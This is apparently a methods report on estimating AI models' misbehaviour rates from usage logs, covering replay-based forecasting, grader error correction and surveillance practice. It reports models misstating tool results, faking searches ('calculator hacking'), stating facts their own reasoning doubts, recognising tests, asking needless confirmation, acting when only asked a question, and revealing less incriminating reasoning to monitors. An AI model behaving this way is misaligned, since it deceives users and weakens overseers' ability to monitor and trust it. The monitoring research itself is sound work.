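The result also depends on the choice of strata. Suppose personal conversations consist of relationship chats, with a rate of 3.4%, and everything else, with a rate of 0.2%. If relationship chats grow from 25% to 31.25% of personal conversations, the personal rate rises from 1.0% to 1.2% with no change in either group's rate. A decomposition with three strata would attribute the whole 0.26 points to the mix. The formula's conduct term covers everything that the strata fail to capture, including changes in how users write about the same topic.

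Anthropic's feedback study compared rates within topics, as the conduct component does, but a full decomposition would need strata that don't overlap. In the December sample, software made up about 40% of conversations, education and careers 38%, and business and finance 26%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so a conversation can belong to several topics. Researchers would have to choose one main topic for each conversation or treat each combination of topics as a stratum.

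### Sign-up date, time since sign-up and calendar date

Researchers may also want to know whether a rate is rising because new kinds of people are joining, because people change as they use the product, or because something changed for everyone. All three could apply to the disempowerment trend. A single regression on sign-up date, time since sign-up and calendar date can't show which matters most, because any two of these determine the third. For example, someone who joined in January and is writing in June must have been a user for five months.

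Demographers call this the age-period-cohort problem, after the equivalent trio of a person's age, the current year and the year of birth. The following rates are invented:

| | In January | In February | In March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined in January | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| Joined in February | | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Joined in March | | | 1.0% |

One explanation is that people's conversations become riskier by 0.1 points for each month they use the product, while the model and the kind of people joining stay the same. Another is that the model gets worse by 0.1 points a month, and each month's new users are 0.1 points less prone to the behaviour than the previous month's. Both explanations fit every cell exactly, and would do so even with a million users per cell.

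Suppose the rate changes by a for each month since sign-up, by p for each calendar month and by c for each month later that someone joined. Adding any number to a and c and subtracting it from p leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore can't determine the three straight-line trends, and a regression program that reports all three has added an assumption.

Researchers can still learn from sudden changes. If the rate jumps on the same day for users from every sign-up month, the cause must be something that happened that day. Researchers can also assume one of the effects is zero, as when Hicke and Tomlinson looked at Copilot users with only a few active days, who had little time to learn. But for such users, the sign-up date and the calendar date are almost the same, so researchers could not distinguish a change in who signs up from a change in the product.

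To study changes in the model, it helps to group responses by the snapshot that produced them instead of by calendar date. When two snapshots are in use at the same time, researchers can compare them among people who joined in the same month. If users choose their own snapshot, those who choose one may still differ from those who choose the other.

### Replaying conversations

The most direct way to separate conduct from use is to keep the conversations and change the model. Researchers take recorded conversations from two periods, remove the last reply from each, and have both the old and the new model write a new one. A grader then scores all the replies. The results might look like this:

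| | Earlier conversations | Later conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| New model | 1.5% | 2.7% |

The rate rises by 1.7 points from the old model on earlier conversations to the new model on later ones. Changing only the model adds 0.5 points on the earlier conversations and 0.9 on the later ones, an average of 0.7. Changing only the conversations adds 0.8 points with the old model and 1.2 with the new one, an average of 1.0. These averages follow the same logic as Kitagawa's, but they don't require choosing strata, because both models answer the same conversations.

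Anthropic could use this method on its disempowerment data if old enough snapshots are still available. It would have to replay both the old and new models rather than use the old model's original replies. People often rate a reply because it was unusually good or bad, and a second attempt by the same model would tend to be more ordinary. If Anthropic compared the original replies with the new model's, it would mistake that difference for a change in conduct.

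A replay of the last reply also leaves the earlier turns unchanged. Sharma and colleagues examined clusters of conversations with reality distortion potential, and in most clusters the distortion grew as the conversation went on. A better model might have prevented this at the third message, but a replay at the fortieth would start from a conversation that the old model had already helped to distort.

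### OpenAI's deployment simulation

In the largest published test of replay, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI forecast a new model's conduct from its predecessor's traffic. They call the method deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from the current model's recent traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it. The part that remains is the prefix.
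2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, fix the grading instructions for each, and count. The rate in the replayed conversations is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real traffic. Check whether the list missed anything important, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecast was.

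Williams and colleagues applied this to the reasoning ("Thinking") versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Roughly 700,000 of the 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations in their sample came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They excluded Temporary Chats, OpenAI employees and conversations with attached files, in addition to the users and accounts that the sampling frame left out.

The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, but also included remarks in the model's reasoning that it was being tested.

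The study compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first, "challenging prompts", uses OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave and covered only nine of the disallowed-content categories. The second assumes that each rate will be the same as the previous model's.

### How good the forecasts were

The simulation predicted the direction of change much better than the challenging prompts did. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the prompts. Each case is one kind of content at one model change. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five.

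Three of the five concerned extremist content. The challenging prompts never produced extremist content from any model, so they predicted no change each time, which counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. The simulation's advantage is therefore real but rests on few cases, and much of it comes from a test too easy to detect any difference. When smaller changes are included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

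The comparison with no change was less favourable. Williams and colleagues registered their hypotheses publicly in advance and scored the GPT-5.4 forecasts by how much probability they gave to the observed counts. If k is the observed rate and p the forecast, the score for one category is

−[k × ln p + (1 − k) × ln(1 − p)],

and lower is better. They averaged the difference in scores over the categories and tested whether the simulation's advantage was larger than chance would produce. The test gave these p-values:

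| Forecasts | Against no change | Against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered on 6 March 2026, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final version therefore provides no evidence that the simulation beats the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues also say that its result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The first row may be the most relevant to a developer deciding whether to release a model, since it shows the forecasts available at the time, which did not clearly beat either alternative.

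The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few categories decide the result. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
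| Presenting uncertain information as certain | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling of false claims about tools almost exactly. It also predicted that untrue statements of fact would halve, but they became more common. Without that category, the simulation's average score would have been better than that of a prediction of no change. Nobody could have known in advance to leave it out, but the overall result is clearly a poor measure of how well the simulation predicted the other 19 categories.

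The simulation's estimate was closer to the observed rate than an assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes because those matter most for safety. That is reasonable, but it favours the simulation, because assuming no change is bound to do badly where the change was large. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be. The simulation's advantage is that it can warn of a change, which an assumption of no change cannot do.

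Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some behaviours are always a hundred times as common as others. The correlation calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. The typical error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 per 100,000 would typically mean a true rate of about 7 or 15. It also reports that the largest errors can be roughly ten times as big.

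### Errors from the replay and errors from the traffic

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product or because users bring different conversations to the new model. Williams and colleagues measured these errors separately after GPT-5.4's release, using three rates for each behaviour:

- A, from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations (the forecast)
- B, from GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations
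- C, from GPT-5.4's actual replies to users

A and B come from the same model and the same replay system, so the ratio A/B measures the effect of different traffic. B and C come from the same model and the same traffic, so B/C measures how faithful the replay is. Multiplying the two ratios gives A/C, the full error. If the replay halves a rate and the older traffic doubles it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right by luck.

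The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the change in traffic between these two models had a fairly small effect on most rates, which is encouraging for separating conduct from use. The effect might be larger for a model that attracts new users or gains important new tools.

The simulation's largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but the rate rose to 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. If different traffic accounts for a factor of at most 2.5, the replay must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that such errors arose mainly because the replays ran on different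 software from ChatGPT itself, a difference they have since corrected.

The simulation was more useful for discovering calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1. When Williams and colleagues later ran their automatic search on a simulation of that release, it found the problem. This is one fairly common behaviour, found in hindsight, so the result doesn't establish how often the search would miss others.

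For GPT-5.4, the search of real traffic found nothing new. Williams and colleagues assumed that the search catches any new behaviour with at least ten cases in the sample. A behaviour in 0.003% of replies would produce about 20 cases in 700,000 conversations, and only about one sample in 200 would contain fewer than ten. They therefore conclude that GPT-5.4 had no new kind of misalignment above that rate in the traffic they studied. This conclusion depends on their assumption about the search. For forecasts, OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

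OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) acknowledged that replaying GPT-5.4's conversations with GPT-5.4 did not always reproduce the real rates. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) therefore compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, instead of with the old one's real traffic. If the replay halves both models' rates, the ratio between them is still correct. Using this comparison, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. The median replay error had fallen to a factor of 1.2.

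This works only if the replay affects both models in the same way, and it may not. The GPT-5.5 card reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts but says that removing personal details from conversations may have caused false alarms, possibly more for one model than for the other. OpenAI also could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against what happened, because it had changed the pipeline too much in the meantime. Forecasts are useful as a track record only if the developer keeps the old pipeline running long enough to score them.

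### Variation while one model is in use

Williams and colleagues also found that the rate for the typical category varied more from week to week under the same model than it did between one model and the next. The difference between models was larger only for the most changeable quarter of categories. Researchers who compared one week of GPT-5.1 with one week of GPT-5.2 could therefore easily attribute ordinary variation to the new model.

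Some of this variation reflects changes in the product rather than in use, because OpenAI updated the system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods. GPT-5.2's period also included Christmas and the start of a new school term.

Some of the week-to-week variation must be chance. The study had about 200,000 conversations from just over seven weeks of GPT-5.2, or roughly 27,000 a week. A behaviour with a rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear in about three conversations a week, and that count could easily fall from five one week to two the next by chance. Comparisons between whole periods are less noisy because they involve many more cases. The weekly results are therefore weak evidence that users' habits change faster than models do.

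Williams and colleagues conclude that forecasts should use prefixes from the most recent traffic. They had used longer periods, hoping to average out seasonal effects. Recent traffic is probably better when the new model will be released within days, but a September forecast based on July conversations would miss the return to school.

### Whether models recognise a replay as a test

Replay would be misleading if the model recognised it as a test and behaved better than usual. To check this, Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete records of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or a test. It classified as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional tests, which included programming tasks, mathematics competitions and tests of scheming.

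The conventional tests were easy to recognise because they looked like exams or asked for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while answering, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's reasoning for signs that it did. Reasoning about oversight or grading appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the tests designed to find misaligned behaviour. On every measure, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real conversations. These results are strong evidence that GPT-5.2 doesn't treat replays of ordinary chats as artificial, though a later model may be better at spotting small differences.

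Some of the remaining differences may come from tools. According to a reply in the online discussion of Williams and colleagues' work, models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly, in both real use and replays.

### Agent sessions with simulated tools

Replaying an agent session is harder because the agent acts on things outside the conversation. It may edit files, run programs and send requests over a network, often hundreds of times in a session. By the time of the replay, the files have changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

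Williams and colleagues had another model invent the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex. The simulating model had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could return the same result for the same command
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands safely
- a database of past tool calls and their results
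- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they gave GPT-5.4 the real and the simulated ending of a session and asked which was real. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This is a good result, but GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the model that invented the tool responses, so it might miss flaws that another judge would notice. A more direct check was to replay GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself. The rates of misaligned behaviour were close to those in the real sessions, though the difference was only just within the margin of error.

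Both models start from the same point in the same sessions, so this method avoids the problem of people giving a more capable agent harder or riskier tasks. The GPT-5.5 card used it to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 and found slightly more misaligned behaviour from GPT-5.5 in several categories, nearly all of low severity. Some of the increase came from cases where GPT-5.5 treated existing work as its own or acted when the user had only asked a question. OpenAI warns that the results apply mainly to its own staff's use, since outside customers bring different tasks.

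OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If both models had the same tasks, the tasks can't explain this difference, but a change in how much misbehaviour the monitor detects might. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor relies on that reasoning, some of the fall could come from misbehaviour that it no longer detects.

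## Errors in the grader and lessons from disease surveillance

A grader can miss conversations that show the behaviour and flag ones that do not. Both errors distort a conduct rate even when the sample is perfect. Diagnostic tests have the same problem, and epidemiologists have worked out how to correct for it.

A test's sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The false positive rate is one minus the specificity. For a rare behaviour, specificity matters far more than sensitivity, because nearly every conversation is a non-case and could produce a false positive.

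Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest uses a language model to estimate the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. They calculate that if the true share is 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missing a tenth of the cases lowers the estimate by only a tenth. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of citation-checking tools, gives a more extreme example of false positives. If 2% of citations were faulty, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flagged would be false alarms.

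### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Let r be the true rate, p the rate the grader reports, Se its sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The grader flags a share Se of the true cases and a share 1 − Sp of everything else, so

p = Se × r + (1 − Sp) × (1 − r).

Solving for r gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapted it to language models used as graders. The table applies it to a grader that flags 0.10% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80%:

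| Specificity | False alarms per 100,000 conversations | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.125% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 0.11% |
| 99.95% | 50 | 0.06% |
| 99.90% | 100 | 0 |
| 99.80% | 200 | −0.125% |

In the third row, the grader flags 100 of 100,000 conversations, and 50 of the flags are false alarms. The grader catches 80% of the true cases, so the other 50 flags imply about 62 true cases. In the fourth row, false alarms account for every flag, so the data are compatible with the behaviour never occurring. The negative rate in the last row is impossible, so either the true specificity is higher than 99.80% or chance produced unusually few false alarms.

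Corrections can be large for common categories too. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) searched British police logs for signs of substance misuse. The model found some evidence in 12.8% of incidents, and the adjusted estimate was 5.0%. A single reviewer supplied the human labels, so the adjusted figure depends on that person's judgement. *AuAu* (2026) applies the Rogan–Gladen formula to an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models. It recalculates the grader's error rates in each bootstrap sample, so the intervals include the uncertainty in those rates.

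### How well researchers need to know the specificity

That uncertainty is often the largest part of the error. If the grader flags none of 500 conversations that humans have judged clean, its estimated specificity is 100% and the corrected rate in the example is 0.125%. If it flags one, the estimated specificity is 99.8% and the corrected rate is −0.125%, so a single false alarm determines whether the behaviour appears to exist. By the rule of three, it takes 6,000 clean conversations without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the specificity is above 99.95%.

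Published studies have run into this problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity for one film catalogue from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero. It kept the uncorrected rates as its main results. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets a corrected rate to zero whenever the formula gives a negative number. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but an average of many such estimates would be too high, because the rule raises negative estimates without lowering those that are too high.

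Lee and colleagues show how to divide a fixed number of human labels between cases and non-cases. For a behaviour as rare as the one in the table, researchers need to check the grader on dozens of clean conversations for every confirmed case. They tend to check it on more cases than clean conversations, because a validation set full of interesting cases looks more useful.

It is also easy to put the wrong error rate into the formula. In *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026), people checked 600 AI agents' posts that a language model had flagged as revealing something about the agent's owner. The model was wrong about 12% of the posts it had flagged with high confidence and 41% of those it had flagged with medium confidence. The study calls these false positive rates, but they are shares of the flagged posts, and the formula needs the share of harmless posts that the model flags. If 12%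 were used as the false positive rate, any observed rate below 12% would give a negative corrected estimate.

Human checks of flagged and unflagged posts are still useful because researchers can combine them in a stratified estimate. The method is the same as in the earlier example of a classifier and a careful grader, with people as the careful grader. It works well for rare behaviours because it doesn't require a separate estimate of specificity.

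### Error rates that differ between models

A grader may have different error rates for different models, for instance because one model's writing style leads to more grading mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models on exam questions and measured the graders by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. When Mistral Large graded biology questions, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's.

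J is the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, so a J of 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator by about eleven. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with error rates from only one of them, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. Graders are usually more accurate than this on clear-cut behaviours, but the problem affects even good graders when the behaviour is rare.

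Suppose an old and a new model both show a behaviour in 0.06% of conversations, and the grader's specificity is 99.95% for the old model and 99.90% for the new one. The grader flags about 0.10% of the old model's conversations and 0.15% of the new one's. Correcting both figures with the old model's specificity gives 0.06% and 0.12%, so the new model appears to show the behaviour twice as often, although the true rates are equal. Researchers who compare snapshots should therefore check the grader separately on each, using labels from people who can't see which model wrote the reply or what the grader decided.

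### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity. It applies the grader to a large sample and has people label a small random part of the same traffic. The labelled part shows how far the grader's rate is from the human rate on average, and the method subtracts that difference:

estimate = grader's rate in the large sample − average of (grader's label − human label),

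where a label is 1 for a case and 0 otherwise.

Consider a grader that flags 12% of 100,000 conversations. People label 1,000 random ones and find 40 that the grader wrongly flagged and 10 that it missed. The grader's rate is too high by (40 − 10) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points, so the estimate is 9%. A variant called PPI++ multiplies the grader's contribution by a number chosen to minimise the variance, so a poor grader has little influence. If the grader also flagged 12% of the labelled conversations, all the methods give the same estimate, but they differ in precision:

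| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 9.0% | 0.90 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 9.0% | 0.82 |
| PPI | 9.0% | 0.71 |
| PPI++ | 9.0% | 0.61 |

People would have to label about 2,200 conversations to match the precision of PPI++ without the grader. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, which agrees with the ranking of the last three methods. A grader is not always worthwhile, whichever method is used. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, Lee and colleagues found that none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to do better than using the human labels alone.

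PPI needs labels from the traffic it describes. If the true rate in the example falls to 4% the next month and the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the grader's uncorrected rate will be 7.8%. Subtracting last month's 3 points gives 4.8%, which is too high, while Rogan–Gladen with last month's error rates gives the correct 4%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this advantage in simulations. Rogan–Gladen is therefore the better choice for old labels or for a validation set with extra cases, provided the grader's error rates have not changed. PPI is better when researchers can label a fresh random sample.

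According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assume that sampling does not depend on earlier results. A safety team breaks this assumption if it chooses which conversations to label based on what looked most alarming the day before, so it needs to record each conversation's probability of selection.

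For very rare behaviours, a random sample of 1,000 labels helps little with any of these methods, because at a rate of 0.06% it would usually contain one case or none. The stratified estimate is then the better choice.

### A new grader breaks the series

When a developer replaces the grader halfway through a study, the measured rate can jump even if the model and its users have not changed. For example, if sensitivity stays at 80% but specificity falls from 99.95% to 99.90%, the measured rate rises by about half while the true rate stays at 0.06%.

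A newer grader is not predictably stricter or better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three open models score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen became more lenient, and Gemma may have become slightly stricter. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific justification for each proposal, so someone who read only its explanations would not have noticed the problem.

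Zhang and Yang recommend a different response to each kind of change:

- If all scores have shifted but their order is the same, adjust the scale.
- If the order has changed, score the old material again, because no adjustment can recover it.
- If the new grader no longer distinguishes good from bad, do not use it.

They suggest checking with about 200 gradings of a fixed set of examples before the switch. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that scoring just 20 essays with both versions revealed four of five shifts between versions. One upgrade moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Such small sets can reveal shifts in scores but are far too small to show a change in specificity from 99.95% to 99.90%.

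The grader consists of a model and its instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026), which studies how to tell a change in the grader from a change in the graded system, creates one test case by giving the same model a stricter scoring prompt. Edits to the prompt therefore belong in the change log too.

The best remedy is to regrade a random sample of old conversations from each month with the new grader. Running both graders side by side for a few weeks is a weaker substitute, because it does not show how to adjust earlier data. Suppose the old grader flags 0.10% of conversations during the overlap and the new one flags 0.15%. If the new grader raises more false alarms, an earlier month's rate of 0.20% should rise by the same 0.05 percentage points, to 0.25%. If it catches more of the true cases, that rate should rise by the same proportion, to 0.30%. Regrading avoids having to guess which adjustment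 is right, but it is impossible once the developer has deleted the old conversations.

### Written case definitions

Even with a perfect grader, the measured rate depends on what counts as a case. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives two figures for the share of ChatGPT conversations about health. When a language model chose one main subject for each conversation from a list of 28, the figure was 10.2%. When a classifier checked every conversation for health content, including emotional support, it was 22%.

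Emotional support accounts for only part of the difference, since it makes up 20% of the health conversations under the wider definition, or about 4.4 of the 22 percentage points. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from conversations where health was secondary, such as a request for a meal plan that mentions diabetes. OpenAI's figure, over 5% of messages worldwide according to Fierce Healthcare, uses a different unit and population. None of the three figures is wrong, but comparing the first with the second would falsely suggest that interest in health had doubled.

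The definition also affects conduct rates. In a hypothetical example, a model gives unsafe advice in 2% of conversations mainly about health and in 0.5% of those that only touch on it. Its rate of unsafe health advice is 2% under the narrow definition and (10.2 × 2% + 11.8 × 0.5%) / 22, or 1.2%, under the wide one, even though the wide one covers more unsafe conversations.

Disease surveillance deals with this through written case definitions. *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, by German, Lee and colleagues, sets out the advice of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A case definition can include symptoms, laboratory results, person, place and time, and can distinguish suspected, probable and confirmed cases. A standard definition improves specificity and makes figures from different sources comparable.

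A log study could use the same levels. A conversation might count as a suspected case if a lightweight classifier flags it, a probable case if a careful grader agrees and quotes the relevant passage, and a confirmed case if two people independently agree. OpenAI's distress estimates used a wider definition for messages than for users, which shows why the definition should also state the unit being counted.

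Written definitions help most with borderline cases. Experts at Pinterest who review the model's false positives find that most come close to breaking the rules and few are harmless. The company uses these examples to tighten the grader's instructions.

### Denominators, complaints and delays

The CDC guidelines also recommend taking the denominator of a rate from the same source throughout. In a log, the denominator can change without anyone noticing. If a model shows a behaviour in 500 of a million conversations, the rate is 0.05%. If the company then starts counting 250,000 abandoned chats that contain only a greeting, the rate falls to 0.04%.

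Epidemiologists distinguish passive surveillance, in which health departments wait for reports, from active surveillance, in which they look for cases. In Vermont, the passive system received unsolicited reports from doctors, while in the active system a health department employee telephoned a random sample of medical practices every week. In Kentucky, active surveillance of hepatitis A in 1983 cost about $4,300 and found nine cases that the passive system would have missed. The health department prevented an estimated seven more cases by treating those patients' contacts.

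User complaints and thumbs-down ratings are a form of passive surveillance, while grading a random sample of the log is active surveillance. Complaints are a poor guide to how common a behaviour is. Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between Pinterest's sampled rates and confirmed user reports, and noted that people don't report content they were looking for. Flattery is probably underreported for a similar reason, since few users complain that a model agreed with them.

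Complaints can reveal problems that nobody has defined beforehand. In 2025, users noticed the faults in Claude's serving software before Anthropic's internal checks detected them. A developer therefore needs both kinds of surveillance, using complaints to find problems and samples to estimate rates.

In sentinel surveillance, a few selected clinics report in detail every week, and officials use the reports to follow trends. The equivalent for AI would be a fixed panel of consenting users whose conversations human reviewers read closely. The reviewers could catch subtle problems, but they would miss any that occurred only outside the panel. The panel would also become less typical of users overall, because its members would gain experience while new users joined the product.

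Reporting delays make the latest figures incomplete. German and colleagues cite a study of *Shigella*, a bacterial infection, in which officials typically learned of a case 11 days after the first symptoms, by which time it could have spread to others. Complaints about a model also arrive late. If 60% of the complaints about a week normally arrive by the following Monday, and 30 have arrived, the eventual total is likely to be about 50. This estimate is wrong if the delay changes, for example because a news story encourages people to complain sooner.

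### The CDC's nine attributes

The guidelines judge a surveillance system by nine attributes, most of which translate directly into something that a developer can measure:

| Attribute | What to check in a log-based system |
|---|---|
| Simplicity | Whether another analyst can repeat the sampling and grading |
| Flexibility | The work needed to add a new behaviour |
| Data quality | The share of records without a model name, time or attached file |
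| Acceptability | The share of users who opt out |
| Sensitivity | The share of true cases that the system finds |
| Predictive value positive | The share of flagged cases that people confirm |
| Representativeness | How closely the frame matches the target population |
| Timeliness | The days between a conversation and the published rate |
| Stability | The share of days on which the system works |

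Improving one attribute can worsen another. A looser definition finds more cases but usually lowers the share that people confirm. Which attribute takes priority should therefore depend on the system's purpose. For instance, high sensitivity is necessary for finding individual users at risk but not for following a trend.

According to the guidelines, a system with low sensitivity can still follow trends if its sensitivity stays reasonably constant. For rare behaviours, the specificity has to stay constant too, and even then the measured trend will be smaller than the true one. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.95%, halving the true rate from 0.062% to 0.031% lowers the observed rate only from 0.10% to 0.075%. A developer would see a drop of a quarter and might think a successful fix had largely failed.

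### When to raise an alarm

A developer who monitors a rate every week needs a rule for deciding when a rise is more than chance. A standard rule in disease surveillance and factory inspection is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It adds up small excesses over several weeks, so it can detect a lasting rise too small to stand out in any single week.

Each week, the rule takes the number of cases x, subtracts the expected number μ and an allowance k, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

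S_new = max(0, S_old + x − μ − k).

It raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. A common choice is to set k to half a standard deviation and h to four standard deviations. Suppose a sample of fixed size normally contains 49 cases a week. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is √49 = 7, so k is 3.5 and h is 28:

| Week | Cases | Cases − 52.5 | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
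| 1 | 52 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 47 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 57 | 4.5 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 62 | 9.5 | 21.5 |
| 6 | 61 | 8.5 | 30.0 (alarm) |

No single week's count is more than two standard deviations above normal, but the total passes 28 in week 6. If the weekly counts are independent and roughly normally distributed, this rule raises a false alarm about once in six and a half years. It detects a lasting rise from 49 to 56 cases after about eight weeks on average. A rule applied to each week separately, with the same false alarm rate, would take about 25 weeks.

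False alarms become more frequent when a developer monitors many behaviours. With 20 independent behaviours, the number OpenAI graded in its deployment simulation, a false alarm would occur about every four months. Clustering by user also makes false alarms more frequent. If the design effect is 2 and the developer ignores it, a single behaviour will trigger one about once a year. The expected count should also vary with the season, and harmonic regression can estimate it for each week.

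The first step after an alarm is to rule out measurement error. German and colleagues note that outbreak investigations often begin by looking for such artefacts, including new tests and greater awareness of a disease. At Pinterest, the team responds to an alarm by grading the same items again and sending the positives that most influence the estimate to experts. If the grader is at fault, the team measures the grader's error rates again and corrects the estimates for the affected days. Regrading the same items is a good first step because it keeps the sample constant, but it can't reveal a change in who is using the product.

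### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends, a disease surveillance project, is the best-known failure of a log-based measure. It used Google searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. It was meant to predict the CDC's figures, which took about two weeks to appear.

*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) describes what went wrong with Google Flu Trends. To build the first version, Google looked through 50 million search terms for those that best matched 1,152 data points from the CDC. With so many candidates, some terms will match by chance or because they follow the same season as flu. Google's engineers had to remove terms about high-school basketball, which is played in winter. The system then missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came outside the usual flu season, and Google revised it.

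The revised version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the estimate was more than double the CDC's. A common explanation was that alarming news coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but it can't explain errors that lasted for two years.

They consider changes to the search engine a more likely cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional search terms, and in February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough. Both changes could increase flu-related searches even if flu cases did not rise. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors, which fits this explanation. The evidence is circumstantial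 because Google never published the system's 45 search terms, so outsiders could not test which had changed.

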